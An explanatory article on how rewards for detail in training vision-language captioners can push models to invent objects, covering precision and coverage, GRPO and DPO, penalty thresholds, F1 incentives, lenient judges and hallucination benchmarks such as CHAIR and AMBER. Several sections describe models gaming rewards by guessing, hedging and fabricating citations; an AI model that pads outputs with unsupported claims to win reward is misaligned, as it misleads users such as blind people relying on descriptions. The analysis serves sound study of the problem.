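# Detail-seeking rewards and object hallucination in vision-language model captions

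## Image captions, invented objects and training by reward

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to answer questions about pictures, read documents and describe photographs. The descriptions now often run to a paragraph or more and cover objects, colours, counts, positions and visible writing, which leaves more room for error. Researchers use the term hallucination for content in a description that the image does not support. Training may be part of the cause. Developers can train a model with a reward, which is a number that a scoring procedure gives to each caption. A reward that rises with detail may lead the model to add details that are not in the picture.

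Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, use the example of a photograph of a man with a cell phone. He wears glasses, and a potted plant stands in the corner. Three captions for such a photograph might read:

- Short: "A man is holding a cell phone."
- Long and accurate: "A man wearing glasses is holding a cell phone. A potted plant stands in the corner."
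- Long and faulty: "A man wearing glasses is holding a cell phone. Two potted plants stand in the corner, and there is a television behind him."

(The faulty caption that Feng and colleagues print also adds a television, but gets colours wrong rather than a count.)

A visual claim is the smallest statement in a caption that can be true or false of the image. The short caption contains two claims, that there is a man and that he is holding a cell phone. The long accurate caption adds the glasses and the plant in the corner, for a total of four. The faulty caption contains those four and adds that there are two plants and that there is a television. The television is an object hallucination, a mention of an object that is not in the image. The wrong number of plants is an attribute hallucination, a wrong property given to something that is in the image. The short caption has neither error,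 but it leaves out the glasses and the plant. Each of these is an omission if it is salient enough that a reader would want it mentioned.

Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the image's relevant facts that the caption states. If the four true claims above are all the relevant facts, the captions score as follows.

| Caption | Claims | True claims | Precision | Coverage |
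|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Long and accurate | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Long and faulty | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

Coverage distinguishes the long accurate caption from the short one, and precision distinguishes it from the faulty one, so both measures are needed. A detail-seeking reward is a training signal that increases with a caption's length, the number of claims it makes or the number of reference facts it matches, and that penalizes false claims little or not at all. Under such a reward, the faulty caption scores at least as high as the accurate one.

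The definitions of hallucination and coverage are unclear in some cases. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CHAIR measure, dealt only with objects, and later taxonomies disagree about how to classify other errors. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, classes a wrong count as an attribute error and gives relations between objects their own category, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) treats number and location as object-level matters. In the broad sense, "attribute hallucination" covers colour, count, position and relation. A caption can also make a claim that may well be true but that nobody could confirm from the image. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) count a statement as hallucinated if it is more specific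 than the image allows: "a beach in Thailand" is an error for a generic tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Coverage also depends on judgement, since someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and nobody expects a caption to list everything.

Blind and low-vision people have the most direct stake in this, because they use the description in place of the image. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 of them for two weeks as they used an image-description application. Participants used it to identify medications, confirm dosages and check food for allergens, where one wrong digit or word matters and the user may have no easy way to check it. The same paper cites work suggesting that users may take length and specificity as signs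 of trustworthiness, which would make a caption padded with detail more dangerous than a sparse one. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that shows blind users where several model responses to one image differ, so that they can spot doubtful claims without seeing the image. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study by MacLeod and colleagues in which some visually impaired people preferred coverage and others preferred correctness.

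Invented objects are also a problem for people who build training data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline in which one vision-language model rewrites the raw web text that accompanies an image into a longer, more detailed caption, and the developers then train a new model on the result. If the rewriting model invents an object and no filter catches it, the new model learns to describe an object that isn't in the image.

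### How a captioning model writes, and where false content can enter

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a patch of the picture. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the caption. In Qwen3-VL, the connector also compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single vector. Extra connectors carry features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve both fine and abstract information. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in a summary of the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, explains that the patch vectors simply go into the language model's context alongside the text.

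The language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the caption already written. A decoding rule picks one token, for instance the most probable, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. The image acts on the caption only through these probabilities. Nothing in the basic procedure goes back to compare a finished claim with the picture.

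False content can enter a caption at several points. One is the encoder and connector, which may lose visual information. *Watch Closely* (2025) reports, for example, that the visual part of the model may not register objects in detail when they occupy a small area of the image, and the caption then omits them or gets them wrong.

The language prior, a model's learned probabilities for which words go together regardless of the image, can also lead it to name an object that isn't there. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a plate of food that a model captioned as having "broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. A classifier using only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, whereas a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

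Because $y_{<t}$ is part of the input, earlier words of the caption influence later ones, including the facts they state. In an example from Feng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described the people in a scene as "several" and then counted five; with its first sentence masked, it counted four. One error can therefore lead to others. For example, once a caption has wrongly placed a television in a room, the model is more likely to add a remote control on the table.

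Training captions also affect hallucination. A model learns to write the kind of caption it trained on, and *Watch Closely* lists overly detailed annotations as one thing that can strain the visual part of the model. Such captions probably train the model to guess, because it can only predict a detail from context when that detail is too small for the encoder to resolve. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) examines a related concern, that models carry over associations from their training images, using a benchmark of training images with certain objects masked out.

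The remaining source, the reward, changes the probability the model assigns to claims with weak or no visual evidence. Unlike the other sources, it supplies no false content of its own. How it changes the probability depends on the training method.

### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest training method. The developer collects images with finished captions and adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token of each caption more probable. The captions may come from people or from a stronger model. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on reward design for captioning, used Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview to write long captions for two million images, then trained a smaller model on them. The method doesn't separately check whether a caption is true, so it makes every token in the caption more probable, whether the token names a real plant or an invented television.

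Reinforcement learning with a reward model replaces the fixed caption with a score. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model that outputs one number instead of text, to give the preferred response of each pair the higher number. Next, the model in training wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters of the model in training. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses an advantage, which is an estimate of how much better a response did than expected. A second learned function, the value function, supplies the expectation. Tokens with positive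 advantage become more probable, and tokens with negative advantage become less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set proportion (for example, 20 per cent) in one round of updates. InstructGPT's training also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) applied the recipe to images. Annotators compared two responses and marked the more hallucinated one, and the reward model received image captions as extra factual information.

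Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, drops the value function. For captioning, the model writes several captions of one image, a scorer rates each of them, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, caption $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

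The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this advantage is entirely a comparison with the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the three captions of the man with the phone earn one point per claim, true or false. Their rewards are 2, 4 and 6, and their advantages are about −1.22 for the short caption, 0 for the long accurate one and +1.22 for the faulty one. Training would push the model towards the caption with the invented television. If the reward is precision instead, the advantages are about 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Training would then discourage the faulty caption, but it would encourage the short caption exactly as much as the complete one. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a caption also receives the caption's single advantage, so "glasses" is encouraged or discouraged along with "television". *ClaimDiff-RL*, which samples eight captions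 per image, treats this mismatch between whole-caption scores and claim-level errors as the central difficulty of training captioners by reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh captions during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train directly on pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same input $x$ (for captioning, the image and the prompt). The loss is

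$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally a copy of the starting point), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred caption gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order count for more in each update. What the model learns therefore depends on how the two captions differ. When the long accurate caption is preferred to the long faulty one, the only difference is the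 two false claims. But if a judge prefers the long faulty caption to the short one because of the extra detail, the model learns to add the television along with the glasses. DPO is one form of preference tuning, the general name for training a model to favour the better of two responses.

### Embellishment and perception failure

Suppose a model trained with a detail-seeking reward wrongly writes that there is a television behind the man. This could be a perception failure, in which the model did not extract the needed information from the image. For example, there may be a dark window that the encoder's vectors do not separate from a screen. It could also be an embellishment, in which the model has the visual information to avoid the claim but makes it anyway because training rewarded claims. The two produce the same caption but need different remedies. A better encoder or a sharper image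 addresses perception failure, while a reward that penalizes false claims addresses embellishment.

Research on hallucination in general already divides along a similar line. *NoLan* (2026) looks for the cause in the language model's priors and tests whether the vision encoder holds the right information when the full model goes wrong. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) argues that poor visual features are a cause in their own right. Neither explanation is specifically about reward. If the encoder's vectors show that there is no television but the model mentions one, the language prior could be responsible without any reward for detail. The language model may also fail to use what the encoder holds. To call the claim an embellishment, one has to show that the visual information was available to the model and that the reward for making claims caused the false one.

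Weak vision and the reward can also both contribute to a single false claim. The dark window looks somewhat like a television, and the model's evidence is weak. A cautious captioner would leave the object out or write "a dark rectangle", but a model that is rewarded for every added claim writes "a television". Either better vision or a different reward would have prevented the error. *Watch Closely* describes a similar interaction between visual errors and language priors, in which a mistake in the visual part leads the language part to make more. Such interactions make experiments harder to interpret. If the television disappears from the caption after the reward is changed, the reward contributed to the error, but the model may still be unable to tell a window from a screen and may just have stopped mentioning either.

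## When a reward for detail pays for guessing

Before a captioner writes that there is a television, it has some evidence for or against one. Suppose this evidence amounts to a probability $p$ that the claim is true. A scorer adds 1 to the caption's reward for every true claim and subtracts $\lambda$ for every false one, while an omitted claim earns nothing. Stating the claim changes the expected reward by

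$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 4 puts it at 0.8. With $\lambda = 0$ the threshold is zero, so making any claim that has some chance of being true raises the expected reward. For example, a model that assigns a 10 per cent probability to a television being present still gains 0.1 points on average by mentioning one.

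In this invented example, a model considers ten claims about an image and gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The model is calibrated, meaning that 70 per cent of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and it states every claim with a probability above the threshold.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Claims stated | Expected true | Expected false | Share true |
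|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.93 | 4.07 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.93 | 1.07 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.68 | 0.32 | 92% |

Removing a penalty of 1 adds four claims to the caption, on average one true and three false. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 removes 0.75 false claims but also 1.25 true ones. No setting of $\lambda$ removes the errors without losing some true detail, because the model can't separate the true from the false among its uncertain claims.

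A model that maximised a reward for precision alone would make only its surest claim. The expected precision of a caption is the average probability of its claims, so adding a less certain claim lowers it. The surest claim by itself has an expected precision of 98 per cent. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, a paper from Apple on rewards for captioning, warn that a model may write overlong captions to raise recall, or shorten them to maximise precision. *ClaimDiff-RL*, which scores a caption on its differences from a reference caption, gives a neutral reward when the judge model finds no differences, since full marks would make short or non-committal captions look good.

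Better perception changes the probabilities. Suppose a sharper view of the same scene moves the ten probabilities to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The expected number of true claims among the ten is still 5.93, but at $\lambda = 4$ the caption now contains six claims instead of four. The expected number of true claims in it rises from 3.68 to 5.64, and the expected number of false ones only from 0.32 to 0.36. With perfect perception, the caption would contain all the true claims and no false ones at any penalty above zero. A slightly better view can remove a true claim from the caption, for example by lowering its probability from 0.85 to 0.75 at $\lambda = 4$, but it never lowers the expected reward.

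At $\lambda = 0$, however, the model with the sharper view still states all ten claims and gets 4.07 of them wrong. So if the reward doesn't penalize false claims, a better vision encoder won't necessarily make the caption more accurate. This is the extreme case, because a real model with a limited caption length would put the claims it is most sure of first.

### F1 as a reward

Many developers want both precision and coverage, and combine them in the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. In terms of claims,

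$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn},$$

where $tp$ is the number of true claims stated, $fp$ the number of false claims stated and $fn$ the number of true facts left out. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes a captioner trained with PPO whose reward includes this score. A judge model splits each caption into single-fact propositions and rules each one true or false from the image.

F1 does penalise false claims, and *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows how strongly for classifiers that decide which labels to attach to an item. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best rule is to state every claim whose probability is at least half of the best attainable F1. The denominator of F1 is the number of claims stated plus the number of true facts, so adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true raises the denominator by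 1 and the numerator by $2p$ on average. This increases F1 only if $2p$ is larger than the current F1.

Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5. An F1 reward therefore never discourages a claim that is more likely true than false, and for any imperfect model it also encourages some claims that are more likely false than true. It is equivalent to a fixed penalty of $\lambda = F/(2-F)$, where $F$ is the best attainable F1, so it is never stricter than $\lambda = 1$. For the ten original claims, F1 calculated from the expected counts peaks at 0.83 with six claims stated. The threshold is then 0.41, just above the claim with probability 0.40, and the equivalent penalty is about 0.70.

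The threshold also depends on everything else the model could say. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the best rule accepts an item with probability 0.1 if it is the most probable in its batch, but rejects it in a large batch where every other item has probability 0.5, because the threshold there is about one third. Suppose a model has ten candidate claims about a blurred photograph, each with probability 0.3. F1 is highest, at about 0.46, when the caption states all ten, of which seven will be false on average. A fixed penalty of 1 would favour stating none of them. If the scorer calculates F1 image by image, the model therefore has the strongest incentive to guess on images where its claims are least likely to be true.

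Lipton and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. Their model tagged biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853, and they set each term's threshold to maximise that term's F1. The model then assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. It had no useful information about these terms, so the best attainable F1 was tiny and the threshold was close to zero.

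The formula does not fit captioning exactly. Ye and colleagues, for example, check precision against the image but coverage against a reference caption, so a true detail that the reference omits counts only toward precision. Guesses at things a reference caption is likely to mention therefore receive more reward than the formula predicts, and guesses at obscure details receive less.

### The same argument for factual questions

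In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a closely related argument about language models that answer questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so whatever the model believes, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

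Their follow-up article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of $L$, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, the same threshold as for captions.

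Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on an indirect influence. Developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark that favours guessing leads them to favour models that guess. Caption training uses the score to update the model's parameters directly. In captions, omitting a detail takes the place of saying "I don't know", and in their 2025 paper Kalai and colleagues list omitting dubious details among the behaviours that binary grading fails to credit. A reward that counts only matched reference facts has the same defect, since an omitted fact and a wrong one both score zero.

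The 2025 paper's treatment of long answers applies less well to captions. The paper suggests counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, while conceding that degrees of error would be more natural. For captions, this rule would reward brevity instead of guessing. If the claims in the ten-claim example are independent, a caption with the four surest claims has a 0.71 probability of being free of error, against 0.98 for a caption with only the surest claim. The incentive to guess therefore depends on scoring claims separately, or at least on giving credit for what a partly wrong caption gets right.

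The 2025 paper also offers a theory of errors that arise during the initial training on text, before any reward. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. That result concerns arbitrary facts that the model has to remember, whereas the facts of a caption are in the image. The paper's letter-counting example is closer to captioning. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model representing its input poorly, which is also what happens in a perception failure with images. This explanation does not require a reward for guessing.

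### Where real models may depart from the argument

The derivation assumes that the model has a probability for each claim and that this probability determines whether it writes the claim. But a vision-language model has probabilities for the next token, which mix visual evidence with the language prior and choices of wording. Even for simple questions, these can be unreliable. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. For the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues told four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, as the argument predicts, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better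 by never answering. Captioners are probably overconfident too, in which case a given $\lambda$ would leave more false claims than the table suggests.

A captioner in training normally learns habits that apply across many images from the scores of whole captions, rather than weighing each claim against a known penalty. Suppose it can mention background objects, and that such claims have probability 0.9 of being right in half of the images and 0.3 in the other half. At $\lambda = 1$, mentioning them only in the clear images earns 0.4 points per image on average. Always mentioning them earns 0.2, which is still more than the zero earned by never mentioning them. If training stops at the habit of always mentioning them, the model will describe backgrounds it cannot make out, even though the penalty would deter those claims if each were weighed separately. Whether training gets past this habit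 is an empirical question, and doing so is harder when every token of a caption shares a single advantage.

Claims within a caption also depend on each other. This doesn't affect how expected rewards add up, since expected values add whether or not the claims are independent. But a model that writes claims in sequence may treat an earlier guess as fact. Suppose there is a television with probability 0.55 and, if there is one, it is switched on with probability 0.9. The claim that a television is switched on is then true with probability 0.495, just below the threshold for $\lambda = 1$. A model that has already written "there is a television" may instead assign 0.9 to the second claim and state that as well. At $\lambda = 0$, each such follow-on claim can only add to the reward.

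Instead of stating a doubtful claim or leaving it out, a captioner can write "possibly a television" or "a dark rectangle", which may be the best description for a reader. Rewards treat such phrases very differently. *ClaimDiff-RL* classifies hedging as a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Its judge counts a hedge as an error where the image supports a definite claim, and a further penalty applies once phrases like "might be" exceed a set limit. This stops a model from hedging everything, but beyond the limit it also penalizes hedges that are justified because the image is unclear.

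The judge model is probably the weakest point in practice. Suppose it misses a share $m$ of the false claims and credits them as true. The effective penalty becomes

$$\lambda' = (1-m)\lambda - m.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 0.3$, the effective penalty is 0.4, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The model in the ten-claim example would state eight claims instead of six, and the expected number of false ones would rise from 1.07 to 2.37. If the judge misses half of the false claims, the effective penalty falls to zero. (A judge that rejects true claims raises the threshold instead.) *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, reports that language models used as judges tend to favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and often fail to detect subtle inaccuracies. The misses are therefore unlikely to be spread evenly. A judge may always catch a false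 mention of an elephant in a living room but often miss a false mention of a remote control on the coffee table, and for claims of the second kind the effective penalty could be close to zero or negative.

### Predictions, and what they leave open

Experiments can test whether rewarding detail encourages guessing. If it does, lowering the penalty for false claims should make captions longer, and the added claims should be less accurate than those the model was already making. Raising the penalty should remove true claims along with false ones. Training with F1 as the reward should produce the most guessing on images whose contents the model has trouble recognizing, and training with a weak judge should make the kinds of error the judge misses more common.

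At least one published result doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that training only moves a threshold. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a precision of 48.2 on the DREAM-1K benchmark for a model rewarded for both precision and recall, and 43.1 for a model rewarded for precision alone. If training only moved a threshold, the model rewarded for precision alone should have been more precise. Perhaps the combined reward also taught the model to extract more from the video, or perhaps the training judge and the benchmark use different criteria for what counts as correct.

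The argument is weakest when used to explain a particular error. If the model states a claim with $p = 0.10$ because $\lambda = 0$, the claim is a clear embellishment, since the model's own evidence was against it. A claim with $p = 0.98$ that turns out false is, for practical purposes, a perception failure, and only a penalty above 49 would have kept it out of the caption. A false claim with $p = 0.55$ falls in between, since it results from both weak evidence and a lenient reward. Researchers cannot infer these probabilities from the share of a caption's claims that are false, so they have to measure separately how well a model can tell true claims from false ones and how readily it makes claims.

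An increase in false claims after training does not prove that the reward caused it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied invented references in text models, using 900 questions on case law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. A preference model that saw only surface features of the citations preferred the post-trained answers 86 per cent of the time, and it gave higher scores to answers with more citations. These results are consistent with the reward encouraging fabrication. But fabrication did not rise more on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and the models may have been following the instruction to supply sources. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require an experiment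 that changes the reward during training.

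## How hallucination benchmarks count errors, and how often they miscount

To find out whether changing the reward adds false claims to captions, researchers have to count those claims before and after the change. Published comparisons mostly rely on a few public benchmarks, each a set of images with a scoring procedure. The benchmarks differ in which errors they count and whether they also measure what a caption leaves out. Some also make frequent scoring errors.

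### CHAIR

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, dates from 2018 and is still in wide use. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in two forms, one per object and one per caption:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

(The original formula has "sentences" where this one has "captions", because captions in 2018 were a single sentence.)

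The images come from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects of 80 classes. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats some two-word names as single terms, so a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. Words that match none of the 80 classes don't affect the score.

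An object counts as present if it appears in either COCO's object labels or the human-written captions for the same image. Each source fills gaps in the other. COCO has a label for "dining table" but none for coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "table". Caption writers leave out many objects that the labels include. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source produces higher and mostly spurious hallucination rates.

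In one published example, a captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions three COCO objects (person, cell phone, bench), one of them false, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1/3 and CHAIR$_s$ is 1. A second captioner left out the bench and scored zero on both. CIDEr, an older measure of word overlap with human captions, was 0.87 for the caption with the invented bench and only 0.54 for the correct one.

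In the example of the man with the cell phone, the long faulty caption mentions a person, a cell phone, a potted plant and a television. Of these four objects, only the television isn't in the image, so CHAIR$_i$ is 25 per cent. The wrong number of plants doesn't affect the score, because CHAIR ignores attributes. The short caption and the long accurate one both score zero, the best possible score, although the short one leaves out the plant.

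### Caption length and the per-caption figure

If a captioner gets each object wrong with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the probability that a caption with $n$ objects contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a captioner has a constant, independent 5 per cent chance of error on each object it mentions, CHAIR$_s$ is 23 per cent for captions with five objects, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. The score almost triples from five objects to twenty, although the captioner is equally reliable about every object.

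Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong object can lead to others, and clustering lowers the per-caption figure. Suppose a quarter of the captions have an error rate of 20 per cent and the rest have none. The average is still 5 per cent, but only about 25 per cent of the twenty-object captions now contain an error. Two models that hallucinate the same share of objects can therefore have very different CHAIR$_s$ scores if their captions differ in length or their errors cluster differently.

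The per-caption figure is still useful to a blind person who relies on a single description and wants to know how likely it is to contain an error. Longer descriptions are riskier in that sense. But someone who wants to know whether a reward makes a model's claims less reliable needs the error rate per claim. The per-object figure can also mislead, because padding lowers it without removing any errors. If a caption with one false object out of four gains four obvious true ones, CHAIR$_i$ falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

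### Questions instead of captions

In POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the tester asks the model whether a particular object is in the image, and the model answers yes or no. There is no caption to parse, and length doesn't affect the result. But because the tester chooses the objects, POPE measures whether a model goes along with a suggested object, while a detail-seeking reward affects which objects the model mentions unprompted.

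Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, compared a model's captions with its answers to yes/no questions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that much of this research uses, describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was there. In about 10 per cent of cases it said no, contradicting its own caption. In those cases, the estimates from a combination of three object detectors tended to match the answer rather than the caption. A model can do well on yes/no questions and still write captions with many invented objects, and Sun and colleagues conclude that yes/no benchmarks may underestimate hallucination in free writing.

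MMHal-Bench also uses questions, but the answers are free-form and a judge model grades them. It covers eight categories of question and twelve topics. The original judge, GPT-4, had no access to the image, so it could only compare an answer with text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *OViP*, a paper on preference tuning, that such a judge introduces considerable errors and hallucinations of its own, and they use GPT-4o instead. Scores from the two judges are not interchangeable, so baseline figures copied from an earlier paper may not be comparable with new results. Neither POPE nor MMHal-Bench measures how much of an image a model would describe without specific questions to answer.

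### Measuring what a caption leaves out

In one part of AMBER, the model answers 14,216 yes/no questions, and in the other it describes 1,004 images. The descriptions are given two scores without a judge model. "Chair" is the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and "Cover" is the percentage of annotated objects that the caption mentions. Liu and colleagues combine them into an F1 score, using 100 minus Chair as the precision. Three rows from their results show why Cover is necessary. OPA-DPO is a form of preference tuning, applied here to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures for GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, come from earlier work.

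| Model | Chair (lower is better) | Cover (higher is better) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.1 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with OPA-DPO | 2.4 | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 78.8 |

The tuned model scores almost twice as well as GPT-4V on CHAIR, but it mentions less than half of the annotated objects, while GPT-4V mentions two thirds. Tuning also lowered the model's F1 score.

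F1 is more sensitive to coverage than to precision here, because coverage is much lower for all three models and a harmonic mean responds mostly to its smaller term. If LLaVA-1.5-7B halved its hallucinations, from 7.1 to 3.55 per cent, its F1 would rise from 65.0 to 65.9, the same gain as from raising Cover by a single point, from 50 to 51. Many readers would value the first improvement far more. Reporting precision and coverage separately is therefore more informative than combining them.

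Object HalBench measures the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, using a language model to pick out the objects. Liu and colleagues report that 51 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contain one. This may be roughly consistent with the 7.1 per cent on AMBER. If each mention has a 7.1 per cent chance of being false, ten independent mentions give a 52 per cent chance of at least one error, though the comparison is only rough because the images differ. OPA-DPO cuts the Object HalBench figure to 6 per cent, but it also lowers the F1 score that Liu and colleagues added to the benchmark from 72.4 to 63.3.

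### Beyond a fixed list of objects

The caption benchmarks described so far count only objects, and CHAIR counts only 80 kinds. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2024) introduces OpenCHAIR, which removes the fixed list. A language model writes varied captions, an image generator turns each into a picture, and the model under test describes the picture. A language model then checks whether each object in the new description fits the original caption. This extends the test to rarer objects, but the generator may draw things the original caption didn't mention, and OpenCHAIR still doesn't measure attributes or coverage.

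DCScore covers claims of every kind. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, a paper from ByteDance, apply it to 400 images with very detailed human descriptions. (The lead author is not the Ye of *BalCapRL*.) A language model splits the caption into its smallest self-sufficient statements, a set $P$, and human experts have already done the same for the reference caption, giving a set $O$. A language model determines the overlap $Q$ between the two sets, and GPT-4o looks at the image and decides which statements in $P$ are correct, giving $P_{\text{true}}$. Precision and recall are then

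$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}.$$

The term $P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q$ stands for the correct statements that the reference doesn't contain. Suppose the reference has ten statements and the caption has eight. Five of the eight are correct and match the reference, two are correct but new, and one is false. Precision is 7/8, or 88 per cent. Recall is (5 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if only matches counted. F1 is 0.70. Without the two new details it would be 0.63, and if both were false it would be 0.56. CHAIR doesn't make this adjustment, so it counts an object that is in the image as a hallucination if the annotators overlooked it.

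DCScore's recall credits correct statements that are missing from the reference, so a caption can raise its recall by adding trivial facts. A caption that matches five of ten reference statements and adds ten trivial but correct ones gets a recall of 15/20, or 75 per cent, although it omits half of what a person thought worth describing. The final DCScore is the average of two F1 scores, one over all statements and one over only those that describe the image directly. The second score limits what a caption can gain from remarks about mood or meaning, but not what it can gain from trivial visual facts.

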